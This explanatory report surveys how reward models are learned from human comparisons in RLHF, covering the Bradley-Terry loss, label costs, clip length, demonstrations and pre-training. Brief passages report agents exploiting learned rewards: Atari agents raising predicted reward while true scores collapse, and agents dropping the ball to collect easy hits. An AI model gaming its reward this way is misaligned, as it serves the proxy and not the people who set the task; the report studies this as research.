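# Feedback efficiency in learning reward functions from human preference queries

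## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action according to its policy (its rule for choosing actions) and receives a number, the reward. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Somebody has to supply the function that computes the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. A person who could not write a formula for a good backflip can still tell which of two attempts looks more like one. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare short clips of the agent's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their answers, and the agent trains on that function.

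The method is now best known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the name language model developers used when they adopted it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses that name for a wider family of methods, which also learn from corrections, ratings and comments in plain language. This report deals with comparisons. Every comparison takes a person's time, so a good method trains a capable agent with few of them, a property called feedback efficiency. The problem is old but still open, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes data collection as a "critical bottleneck".

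### The training loop

Most current methods are variations on a design from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who trained simulated robots and Atari players that never saw the task's own reward or the game's score. Their system keeps two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and improves both in a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records what happens.
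2. The program cuts clips from the recordings, one to two seconds long in these experiments, and arranges them in pairs.
3. A teacher (whoever answers, a person or a program) watches a pair and picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declares the two impossible to compare. Each such question is a preference query, and each answer is a label.
4. The program adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the labels collected so far.
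5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts, and the agent goes back to acting.

Acting, labelling and fitting the reward model run in parallel, each using the latest output of the others, so the agent does not wait for the teacher. In the robot experiments, a quarter of the labels were for clips of an untrained policy moving at random, and the rest came at a decreasing rate during training. Spreading the labels over training matters because the policy keeps changing and reaching situations that no label covers. When Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised this part sometimes behaved bizarrely.

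### From predicted rewards to a probability

The reward model scores single steps, but the teacher judges whole clips. To connect the two, the program adds up the predicted rewards over each clip. Write R(A) for the sum over clip A and R(B) for the sum over clip B. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, then gives the probability that the teacher prefers A:

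P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose the sums are 3.0 for A and 2.0 for B. Then exp(3.0) is about 20.1 and exp(2.0) is about 7.4, so the predicted probability that the teacher chooses A is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two reward sums. Sums of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, so no number of comparisons could tell the two cases apart. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that the data can identify differences in reward but not its absolute level. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to a standard range before the policy trained on them. A larger difference gives a more confident prediction,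 so sums of 3.0 and 0.0 would give a probability of 0.95.

Fitting the reward model means making the teacher's actual answers as probable as possible. The usual measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, which for one label is

loss = −μ(A) × log P(A over B) − μ(B) × log P(B over A)

Here μ records the answer: μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the teacher chose A, the reverse if the teacher chose B, and both are one half for a tie. The logarithm is the natural one. For the pair with sums 3.0 and 2.0, the possible answers work out like this:

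| Teacher's answer | Loss | What training does to the gap between the sums |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.31 | widens it slightly |
| B is better | 1.31 | narrows it strongly, and reverses it if such answers keep coming |
| Equally good | 0.81 | narrows it towards zero |
| Cannot compare | none | nothing, because the program discards the query |

The strength of the push equals the difference between the predicted probability of A and μ(A). An answer of "A" pushes with strength 0.27 and an answer of "B" with strength 0.73, so the surprising answer has nearly three times the effect. If the gap had been 5 instead of 1, the expected answer would have pushed with a strength below 0.01. A label that confirms a confident prediction changes the reward function very little, which is the basic reason it matters which comparisons the teacher sees.

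Surprising answers can also be mistakes. Under the plain formula, if a teacher presses the wrong key on a pair whose predicted rewards differ by 10, the loss is 10, which is enough to distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then never drops below 0.05, and the same mistake produces a loss of about 3.

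A label records which clip was better, but not why. In the robot tasks, a 1.5-second clip covered between 15 and 60 steps, and which of those steps led the teacher to prefer it has to be inferred from many overlapping comparisons. The reward model also assumes that people choose by summed reward, which is doubtful. For example, a robot might walk towards its goal in one clip and away from it in another, without reaching it in either. If reward comes only on arrival, both sums are zero and the model predicts that each clip is equally likely to be chosen, though most people would pick the one where the robot is getting closer. Kaufmann and colleagues report a proposal from Knox and others to score each clip by its regret instead, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Regret fits human choices better in their tests, but computing it requires knowing the optimal policy,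 which is what training is supposed to find, and summed reward has remained the standard.

The same formula applies to language models, with two responses to one prompt in place of the two clips. The reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number, scores each response as a whole. Liu and colleagues point out that training only the last layer, with the network's internal features held fixed, reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses.

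### Several reward models instead of one

A single reward model makes a prediction for every pair, including pairs unlike any the teacher has judged, and the prediction alone does not show whether a pair is one of these. An ensemble of reward models, trained on the same labels from different starting points, helps identify such pairs because the models come to agree only where the labels determine the answer.

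Christiano and colleagues used three reward models, each trained on a random sample of the labels drawn with replacement, so their training data differed slightly. The policy trained on the average of their rescaled outputs. The models were also used to choose which pairs to show the teacher, a method called disagreement sampling. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, computed each model's prediction for every pair, and sent the teacher the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A pair would go to the teacher if the models put the chance that A wins at 0.95, 0.50 and 0.10, but probably not if they put it at 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74. Christiano and colleagues called this rule a crude approximation, and its practical value is discussed later, along with other ways of choosing pairs.

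### Old experience under a new reward

An on-policy reinforcement learning algorithm learns only from what the current policy has just done, then discards the data. An off-policy algorithm stores each step in a replay buffer, a large memory of states, actions and rewards, and reuses it many times, even after the policy has changed a lot. Off-policy learning is usually less stable but learns more from each step.

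Every time the reward model changes, the rewards stored in the replay buffer go out of date. A step that earned 0.8 under the old reward model might earn 0.1 under the new one, and an agent that learns from the stored 0.8 is pursuing a goal that the teacher has since corrected. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues used on-policy methods, which tolerate changing rewards because they keep little past experience.

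*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) avoids this problem by recomputing every reward in the replay buffer after each update of the reward model. The stored states and actions are still valid, so only the rewards need replacing. This relabelling takes some computation but no human time. On a simulated four-legged walking task, the same off-policy agent performed much better with relabelling than without it.

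### Two kinds of efficiency

Sample efficiency is how well an agent performs for a given amount of interaction with its environment. Feedback efficiency is how well it performs for a given number of labels. The backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot shows how far apart the two can lie. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot needed about 900 answers, less than an hour of one person's time, while it accumulated some 70 hours of simulated experience. (Usage is loose: the same post praises the low number of answers as "sample efficiency".)

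Simulated experience is easier to get than human attention, so it often makes sense to use more experience to reduce the number of labels needed. But an algorithm that needs more experience may also need more labels. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor feedback efficiency of earlier systems to their on-policy algorithms, which need a great deal of experience. This is likely because a slow learner produces poor clips for longer, so the teacher uses up labels comparing bad clips with slightly worse ones.

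Measuring feedback efficiency requires a score that the agent never sees. Researchers usually take a task that already has a reward function, hide that function from the agent, and have a program use it to answer the queries. This simulated teacher provides labels instantly, and the experimenter can compute the agent's true return, the total reward it earns under the hidden function. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, divides the true return by the return that ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with full access to the reward, and repeats the run with different label budgets (the maximum number of labels a run may use). A result of 1.0 means that the agent trained on labels earned as much as the agent trained on the real reward. In the 2017 robot experiments, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except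 on one task where they did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stood upright.

### Before deep networks

Two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. One of them, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, followed up with *APRIL* (2012), which aimed mainly to reduce the number of queries. They had swarm robots in mind, for which an expert can neither write a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour. In their method, the agent shows one complete run, and the expert says whether it beats the best run so far. APRIL describes each run by the share of time it spends in various clusters of sensor and motor readings, and learns a weight for each cluster. It then searches for the policy whose next run looks most promising, considering both the chance that the new run is better and the chance that the previous best remains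 so. In tests on two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and dosing a simulated cancer patient, a program acted as the expert. After about 15 comparisons, APRIL performed as well as a method that started from an expert's demonstration.

In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had the teacher compare pairs of short clips that start from the same state, rather than complete runs. They kept a probability distribution over the policy the teacher might have in mind, and did not learn a reward function. They assumed that the teacher prefers whichever clip is closer to what that policy would do. On the hill-climbing car, 50 carefully chosen queries worked as well as more than 500 random ones. On a balancing bicycle and a swinging two-link robot, careful choice barely helped. Later work has repeatedly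 found large savings on some tasks and little or none on others.

Wilson's group specified by hand the quantities that the policy could use, such as the car's position, its speed and products of the two. Akrour's clusters came from an automatic procedure that needed no knowledge of the task, although Christiano and colleagues describe both predecessors as relying on hand-coded features. In both cases, the learner had a modest number of weights to determine, and a few dozen answers can provide much of the information needed. A neural network that reads raw Atari screens has far more to learn, so the 2017 system used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's. It used less than ten times as much human time, because a clip of a second or two takes much less time to watch than a complete run.

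### Where the loop can save labels

Researchers have three main levers for bringing the number down, and each acts at a different point in the loop.

Pair selection happens at step 2, after the agent has produced its recordings and before the teacher sees any of them. Disagreement sampling is one selection rule. Any such rule can choose only from clips the agent has already produced.

An untrained agent moves at random, so the first clips it produces give a teacher little basis for preferring one over another. In unsupervised pre-training, the agent practises varied behaviour before the teacher labels any pairs, so that even the earliest pairs show recognisable differences.

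Exploration acts at step 1, each time the agent goes back to its environment. An exploration bonus, extra reward for visiting states that are new or uncertain, changes which recordings the program can choose from. *UBP2* (2026) uses uncertainty to direct exploration in an agent that begins with no earlier data and no pretrained reward model. Unlike the other two levers, exploration involves a tradeoff, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe as a new form of an old dilemma. When the agent spends time in places that look bad because a label there would be informative, it has less time to get better at what the teacher already seems to like.

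## Why it takes so many comparisons

Each answer to a preference query gives the program very little to learn from, and information theory puts a number on how little. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If the program already gives clip A a probability p of winning, the teacher's choice carries on average

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits, which reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. A teacher who takes 4 seconds per query and never pauses gives 900 answers an hour, and so at most 900 bits. (Allowing ties raises the ceiling to about 1.6 bits per query, but only if all three answers are equally likely.) Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, put the real rate at "only a few hundred bits per hour".

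The paper shows no calculation, but two of its other figures give a similar result. It assumes 750 labels an hour, and its human teachers got 5 to 10% of answers wrong. Because the program cannot tell which answers are wrong, each answer can carry at most 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate and 0.53 bits at 10%. That gives at most about 400 to 535 bits an hour, even if every pair is evenly matched.

Ignoring ties, each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so the 5,500 labels that Christiano's group collected for an Atari game hold at most 5,500 bits, about as much as a hundred words of plain text. The reward model fitted to them has more than 60,000 adjustable weights, going by the layer sizes in the paper, and could memorise the answers without learning anything general. Ibarz and colleagues, who used the same network, held back about 37% of their labels from training to detect such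 memorisation.

A score from 1 to 8 could carry three bits, more than a choice can, but Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tried replacing the comparisons with each clip's exact true reward, supplied by a program. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because rewards vary so much in size that they are harder to predict, and neither method was consistently better on Atari. Some language model developers have asked teachers to rate how strongly they prefer a response on an eight-point scale. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they then reduced the answer to a plain choice before training the reward model.

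### What the answers cost

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. With those labels, the robot agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari results were mixed, and on Q*bert an agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer a query, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

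The same paper compares labour and computing costs for an Atari game. About 5,000 labels took five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. A day of training on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. Halving the labels would have reduced the total from about $61 to $43, and if that had required longer training, the extra computing could have cost more than the $18 saved.

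This reasoning depends on teachers being cheap and questions being quick to answer. Teachers can still be cheap. AFP reports that Anthropic requires its subcontractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. At that rate, five hours of judging Atari clips would cost $80, or just under 2 cents a label. The questions have changed more, because a teacher comparing two responses from a language model may have to read several paragraphs and check whether they are true. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, so 5,000 labels would cost at least $5,000. A label from an AI model costs less than 1 cent by his estimate.

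Expert judgement costs even more. Recruiters are offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Condensed matter physicists can get $170 and software engineers up to $120. These rates are for AI training work in general, including comparing responses, and they vary widely. On December 4, 2026, advertised rates for law, medicine and finance work ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to *The AI Training Rate Card* from the job board AITraining.jobs. If an attorney paid $400 an hour needs ten minutes to compare two draft contracts, a single label costs about $67.

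At such prices, labour costs more than computing instead of less. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing for that year's leading models. They count only the final training runs, not the experiments before them, so the ratio overstates labour's share of the whole budget. Their most extreme case is SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. Training it took $360 of computing, and they estimate that its 600 annotated examples cost about $60,000. These were worked examples, not comparisons, and the price of $100 each is a guess. But even at a tenth of that price, the human work would have cost about 17 times as much as the computing, and halving the amount of human work would have saved nearly half the total cost.

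Buyers also pay for labels they never use. Lambert describes a typical contract for about $500,000 of preference data, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer usually throws out more of the early batches than of the later ones, because buyer and seller are still working out what they want from the teachers. Data that does not fit straight into the buyer's training system often goes stale before anyone can use it.

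### Where the answers go to waste

Most answers carry much less than one bit of useful information. The first clips come from the untrained policy and give a teacher little basis for choosing, yet they took up 175 of the 700 labels for a robot task. On some tasks, collecting more labels does not solve the problem. When Ibarz and colleagues trained agents from comparisons alone, the agents made no progress on the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and on Hero, going from 1,133 labels to 6,800 brought no benefit. All three games require a lot of exploration before anything good happens, and a teacher cannot reward behaviour that never appears in a clip.

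Once the agent improves, many pairs have an obvious winner. The formula for H(p) shows the cost, provided that the reward model's confidence is justified:

| Predicted probability that A wins | Average information in the answer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 0.73 | 0.84 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.29 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

A query whose answer the reward model can already predict with 99% confidence supplies only about a twelfth as much information as one where the model gives both answers equal odds. As the model improves, more of the pairs drawn at random have predictable answers. Even a query with equal odds may not be useful, because if the two clips look the same, the teacher may simply guess, and that guess is recorded as a preference.

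Other comparisons end in ties. In games where points are rare, most short clips contain none, and a simulated teacher comparing two such clips calls a tie. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they were not too common. But a reward model that predicts zero everywhere already fits a tie between two uneventful clips perfectly. Ibarz and colleagues found a high proportion of ties in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and concluded that rare rewards make learning from preferences harder.

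Even a clear answer leaves out the size of the difference. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. To learn that the second gap is larger, the reward model needs other comparisons that happen to connect the two, such as a clip with one 100-point event beating a clip with five 11-point events. In the submarine game Seaquest, the labels failed to convey how much more it was worth to collect all the divers and bring them to the surface than to shoot enemies, and the agent never learned to surface. (The way the experiment handled the end of a game also discouraged it.)

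Labels also become less useful as the policy's behaviour changes from what they describe. The 2017 Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels.

Human teachers make mistakes, and in the 2018 experiments they did so 5 to 10% of the time. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect by having a simulated teacher make deliberate errors at various rates. Errors at the human rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, perhaps because so few labels there are informative that a handful of wrong ones can outweigh them. In the 2017 Atari experiments, a set of human labels often worked only about as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labeling errors and inconsistency between contractors both contributed.

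Collecting more labels tends to average out random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a consistent misunderstanding. In Pong and Breakout, the human teachers in the 2018 study cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agents learned to sometimes drop the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. More labels from the same teachers would only have reinforced this behavior. Clear instructions are an easy precaution. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging any clips, and to press "can't tell" if a clip confused them.

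The last source of waste is that each answer has to be divided among many predicted rewards, even when the teacher is perfect and the pair is well chosen. An Atari clip in these experiments was 25 steps long, so a comparison of two clips involved 50 predicted rewards. The 6,800 labels in the largest 2018 runs covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or less than 1%. Ibarz and colleagues found that predicted and true rewards generally agreed better when summed over 1,000 steps than over 25. The reward model predicted the total reward for a long stretch of play fairly well, but was less accurate about which moments had earned it. They connect these timing errors with a failure that appeared when they trained new agents on a finished reward model and collected no more labels. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these agents found ways to increase the predicted reward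 while their real scores collapsed.

### How long a clip should be

Shorter clips would spread each label over fewer steps, down to a single step. Christiano and colleagues tried single steps on the robot tasks and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. In the 2021 PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues also found that longer clips worked better than single steps for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. In both tests the teacher was a program that reads the hidden reward and has no difficulty judging a single step, so the advantage of longer clips must have come from how the reward model learns. Lee and colleagues think that longer clips give it more context. A label also bears on dozens of predicted rewards when it compares two clips, but on only two when it compares single steps.

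Another reason to prefer longer clips is that people need time to work out what they are looking at. Christiano and colleagues found that this took their contractors a while however short the clip was. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. They also found that a longer clip was much more helpful than a shorter one but much less helpful per frame, probably because neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing.

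These two findings favour the shortest clip at which judging time has begun to grow in proportion to length. If a half-second clip takes 3 seconds to judge and a 1.5-second clip takes 4, the longer clip is the better choice because it shows three times as much behaviour for a third more of the teacher's time. Beyond the point where judging time becomes proportional, doubling the clip length doubles the time but less than doubles what the reward model learns, so two queries with shorter clips teach the model more than one with longer clips. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for the shortest clip that reached this point, and settled on 1.5 seconds for robots and 1.7 for Atari.

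The right clip length depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues suspect that human labels failed on Q*bert because short clips of the game are confusing. Short clips are probably also confusing for any behaviour whose purpose becomes clear only at the end, such as a robot backing away from a table to walk around it. For a new task, it makes sense to time a few people on clips of several lengths before collecting the full set of labels.

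The experimenter chooses the clip length once. The three methods introduced earlier (pair selection, unsupervised pre-training and exploration) are meant to reduce the other sources of waste, but none of them directly addresses how one label is divided among many steps.

| Source of waste | Lever meant to reduce it | How it is supposed to help |
|---|---|---|
| Early clips look alike and are hard to judge | Unsupervised pre-training | The agent shows varied, recognisable behaviour before the first query |
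| The agent never reaches behaviour worth rewarding | Exploration | A bonus for new or uncertain states brings new behaviour into the clips |
| The answer is obvious | Pair selection | The program asks about pairs on which its reward models disagree |
| Neither clip contains anything to prefer | Pair selection and exploration | The program skips uneventful pairs, and the agent produces fewer of them |
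| Labels age as the policy changes | Pair selection | The program favours clips of what the agent does now |
| Teachers err | Pair selection | The program avoids pairs too similar to tell apart, while clear instructions and an allowance for errors in the loss limit the remaining damage |
| One label covers many steps | None directly | Clip length sets how many steps share a label, at some cost in context |

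## Starting from a better policy

The first clips show only what the agent's initial policy does. When that policy is random, the clips are hard to judge. Lee and colleagues point out that they also cover few of the states the agent could reach, which limits how informative any answer can be.

Poor early clips also affect later ones, because the next clips come from a policy trained on a reward model fitted to the first labels. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 passes over the first labels before the agent began to learn, because a policy trained on the output of an untrained reward model may develop behaviour that later training never corrects. This gets more out of the first labels but doesn't improve the clips. To improve the clips, a person can demonstrate the task, or the agent can practise without a goal. A developer who has worked with the same robot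 before can also reuse a reward model from related tasks or a log of past behaviour.

### Demonstrating the task

An agent that begins by imitating a person shows purposeful behaviour from the first clip. (Language model developers do something similar when they fine-tune a model on written examples before collecting comparisons.) Ibarz and colleagues tested the idea on Atari in 2018, with this protocol:

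1. An expert plays the game. A professional game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each one.
2. The policy learns to imitate the expert. Its network estimates the future reward of every possible action, and an imitation loss pushes the estimate for the expert's action above all the others by a fixed margin.
3. The imitating policy plays, and the teacher labels 500 pairs of clips drawn at random from its play.
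4. In some runs, the program adds 1,000 automatic labels. It pairs each of those clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better.
5. The reward model trains on all these labels.
6. The policy trains on the demonstrations a second time, because part of its learning rule needs a reward for every step and the reward model can now supply one.
7. The usual loop begins, with 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each and new labels at a decreasing rate. The demonstrations stay in the replay buffer, and the imitation loss stays switched on.

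The experiment covered nine games, with 50 million steps per run and three runs per condition. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and shorter schedules had half, a quarter or a sixth as many. A simulated teacher answered the queries in most runs. For comparison, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents from demonstrations alone and from labels alone.

Demonstrations with labels beat demonstrations alone in every game except Private Eye, and in six of the nine games they did so even with the shortest schedule. Adding demonstrations to labels gave less uniform results. Scores rose greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Hero and Q\*bert. The first three are the games where labels alone had achieved little or nothing, however many the teacher gave. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Scores did not rise significantly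 in the other games, and they fell in Enduro.

These are the average scores for the six games where Ibarz and colleagues report a score for both kinds of agent, all with 6,800 labels. The runs with demonstrations also used automatic labels.

| Game | Expert | Agent with demonstrations | Agent without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 5,800 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 3,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 1,000 |
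| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 100 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

In Breakout, Pong and Enduro, agents without demonstrations already outscored the expert, so there was little to gain from imitation. In Enduro, the imitation loss kept pushing the agent to drive as slowly as the expert. Even a strong expert does not guarantee success. The Seaquest expert averaged more than 74,000 points, but agents trained on its demonstrations never learned to surface.

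On Q\*bert, the demonstrations may have helped partly by compensating for a learning algorithm that played the game badly. Without them, agents scored 7,800 with 3,400 labels and only 5,800 with the full 6,800, so the full schedule was not hard to beat. The 2017 system, which used a different algorithm, had reached 13,000 with 5,500 labels and no demonstrations.

#### What demonstrations cost

Across the nine games, Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance, even counting the time the expert spent playing. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, the full labeling schedule takes about nine hours, while the demonstrations took between 12 minutes (for Breakout and Private Eye) and 84 minutes (for Q\*bert). The Q\*bert agent with 1,100 labels therefore needed about three hours of human time. Most of these hours are hypothetical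 because a program gave the answers.

A developer probably needs less demonstration data than this. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, produced a significant improvement, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

#### How demonstrations fail

Automatic labels rest on the assumption that anything the expert does is better than anything the agent does. They helped in Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, where the expert was far ahead. In Private Eye, the teacher's labels seriously hurt performance unless they were combined with automatic ones. Automatic labels lowered the score in Breakout, where the best strategy is to tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it, which the expert never did.

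Ibarz and colleagues tried fading out the imitation loss during training so that the agent could outperform a weak expert. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They also found by accident that the recordings must closely match what the agent sees. A small misalignment in how they blanked out the on-screen score reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

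People cannot demonstrate some tasks because they would have to control the agent's body to do so. This is easy with a joystick but very hard with a robot that has dozens of joints and is not shaped like a human, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2017.

#### Staying close to the expert

More recent work uses demonstrations to limit where the agent looks for a good policy. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm called BRIDGE. It first fits a policy to the demonstrations, then defines a region around that policy that very probably contains the expert's policy. After that, it compares only policies inside the region. The region's radius shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations roughly halve it.

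They prove a bound on regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over all rounds of comparison. With T rounds and n demonstrations, and leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, it is

regret ≤ √T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n × γ)

where γ is the smallest probability with which the expert takes any action it ever takes in a given state and moment. For 200 rounds, the first term is about 25 with 10 demonstrations and 6 with 1,000. A hundred times as many demonstrations reduce it by a factor of four. The second term falls by a factor of ten, but it starts out very large if the expert does some things only rarely.

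In two small grid-like problems and two simulated robot tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than either imitation or preference learning alone, averaged over 20 runs. The proof assumes that the expert's policy is the best one, so it does not apply in a case like Enduro. In practice, a region that is too large hardly narrows the search, while one that is too small can exclude the best policy, which no number of labels will then recover.

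### Practising without a goal

Unsupervised pre-training needs no expert. Before the first query, the agent spends some time trying to reach states unlike those it has already visited. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues reward this practice with a bonus derived from entropy, a measure of how widely the agent's visits are spread:

H = −average of log p(s)

Here p(s) is the density of visits around state s. It is high in places the agent keeps returning to and low in places it rarely sees. The agent cannot compute p(s) exactly, but it can estimate it from the N states in its replay buffer. Suppose the k-th nearest of them lies at distance d from s. A ball of radius d around s then contains about k of the N states. The volume of the ball is c × d^q, where q is the number of quantities that describe a state and c is a constant, so

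p(s) ≈ k / (N × c × d^q)

−log p(s) ≈ q × log d + log(N × c / k)

The last term is the same for every state, and q only multiplies the result. To spread its visits more widely, the agent can therefore simply seek out states where log d is large, and this is the bonus:

bonus(s) = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest visited state)

For example, suppose a robot on a straight track has visited the positions 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres, and k is 3. If it moves to 0.25, the third-nearest visited position is 0.15 metres away and the bonus is log 0.15, or −1.90. If it moves to 1.4, the third-nearest is 1.2 metres away and the bonus is 0.18. Once the robot has also visited 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, a move to 1.45 earns −1.90 again, so it has to go elsewhere for a larger bonus. Using the third-nearest position instead of the nearest keeps the bonus for a new area high after a single chance visit.

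PEBBLE's agents practised for 10,000 steps, about ten episodes, before the first query. The learned reward then replaced the bonus. The practice data stayed in the replay buffer, and PEBBLE's relabelling made it useful for the real task too.

#### Results on walking and running

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their own version of the 2017 method built on a newer on-policy algorithm. Using labels from a simulated teacher, they trained a cheetah to run, and a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot to walk, with ten runs per condition. They measured each method against its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE matched this reference with 1,400 labels, while Preference PPO fell short of its own even with 2,100.

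PEBBLE also had an off-policy algorithm and a different rule for choosing pairs, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training. A better test added the same pre-training to Preference PPO and changed nothing else. Performance improved for the walker and the four-legged robot, but Lee and colleagues mention no improvement for the cheetah.

The benefit seems to depend on the kind of task. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, found that unsupervised pre-training made no large difference when a robot arm had to open doors or push objects. They suggest that a walking robot can quickly explore enough of its possible states, whereas an arm has to reach a particular object and manipulate it in a particular way. The bonus also rewards distance of any kind, so an arm can collect a large bonus by moving around without touching anything.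 PEBBLE learned six tasks of this type, but with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 labels.

#### The backflip, in 2017 and 2021

Christiano and colleagues used 900 queries to teach the one-legged Hopper robot to do backflips. Four years later, Lee and colleagues taught it a backflip with 50. The two demonstrations differ too much to show that labels had become 18 times as effective, since the learning algorithms, the rules for choosing pairs and the teachers were all different. Both groups of researchers acted as their own teachers and knew what feedback their systems needed. Neither group reports the smallest number of queries that would have worked, or how often a repeat would have succeeded. Each group judged success by watching, because a backflip has no official score.

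The number of queries also depends on how the task is defined. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), a Hopper learned double backflips from 300 human queries, with a reward model that accounts for earlier events in the clip. An agent with an ordinary reward model, which cannot count rotations, failed to learn them. The 300 queries are six times as many as PEBBLE used, but it would make little sense to call the method less efficient, because the tasks differ.

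A controlled test would use the same simulated teacher and the same score for every method. This is feasible because Christiano and colleagues wrote a backflip reward function by hand, and *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) uses it to answer Hopper queries automatically. Running each method several times at each of several label budgets would show how many labels it needs.

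### Reusing a reward model from related tasks

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers already knows much of what it takes to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh use such experience to prepare a reward model that adapts to a new task after a few labels. Their method, model-agnostic meta-learning, looks for starting weights from which learning is fast. For each old task, the program does the following:

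1. It takes a trial training step on that task's labels, which moves the weights from w to w′ = w − α × (gradient of the loss at w), where α is the step size.
2. It measures the loss at w′.
3. It adjusts w itself so that the losses after the trial steps, summed over the tasks, become smaller.

The resulting w must become a good reward model for a task after one or a few steps of adaptation, but it need not be good for any one task beforehand. On a new task, the teacher's labels arrive in batches, and after each batch the program resets the reward model to w and adapts it to all the labels collected so far. Hejna and Sadigh also tried continuing from the model's latest weights, which usually still beat PEBBLE but did worse than resetting.

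Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They used ten tasks for preparation and six others for testing. Budgets for the new tasks ranged from 200 labels, for closing a window or a door, to 2,500, for sweeping an object into a hole. That is a twentieth of the largest budgets PEBBLE had used. The agents did as well as agents trained on the true reward in every task except pressing a button, whereas PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels. Hejna and Sadigh ran PEBBLE without its unsupervised pre-training because they had found that the pre-training helped little here. In three of the tasks, they could halve the budget again with almost no loss.

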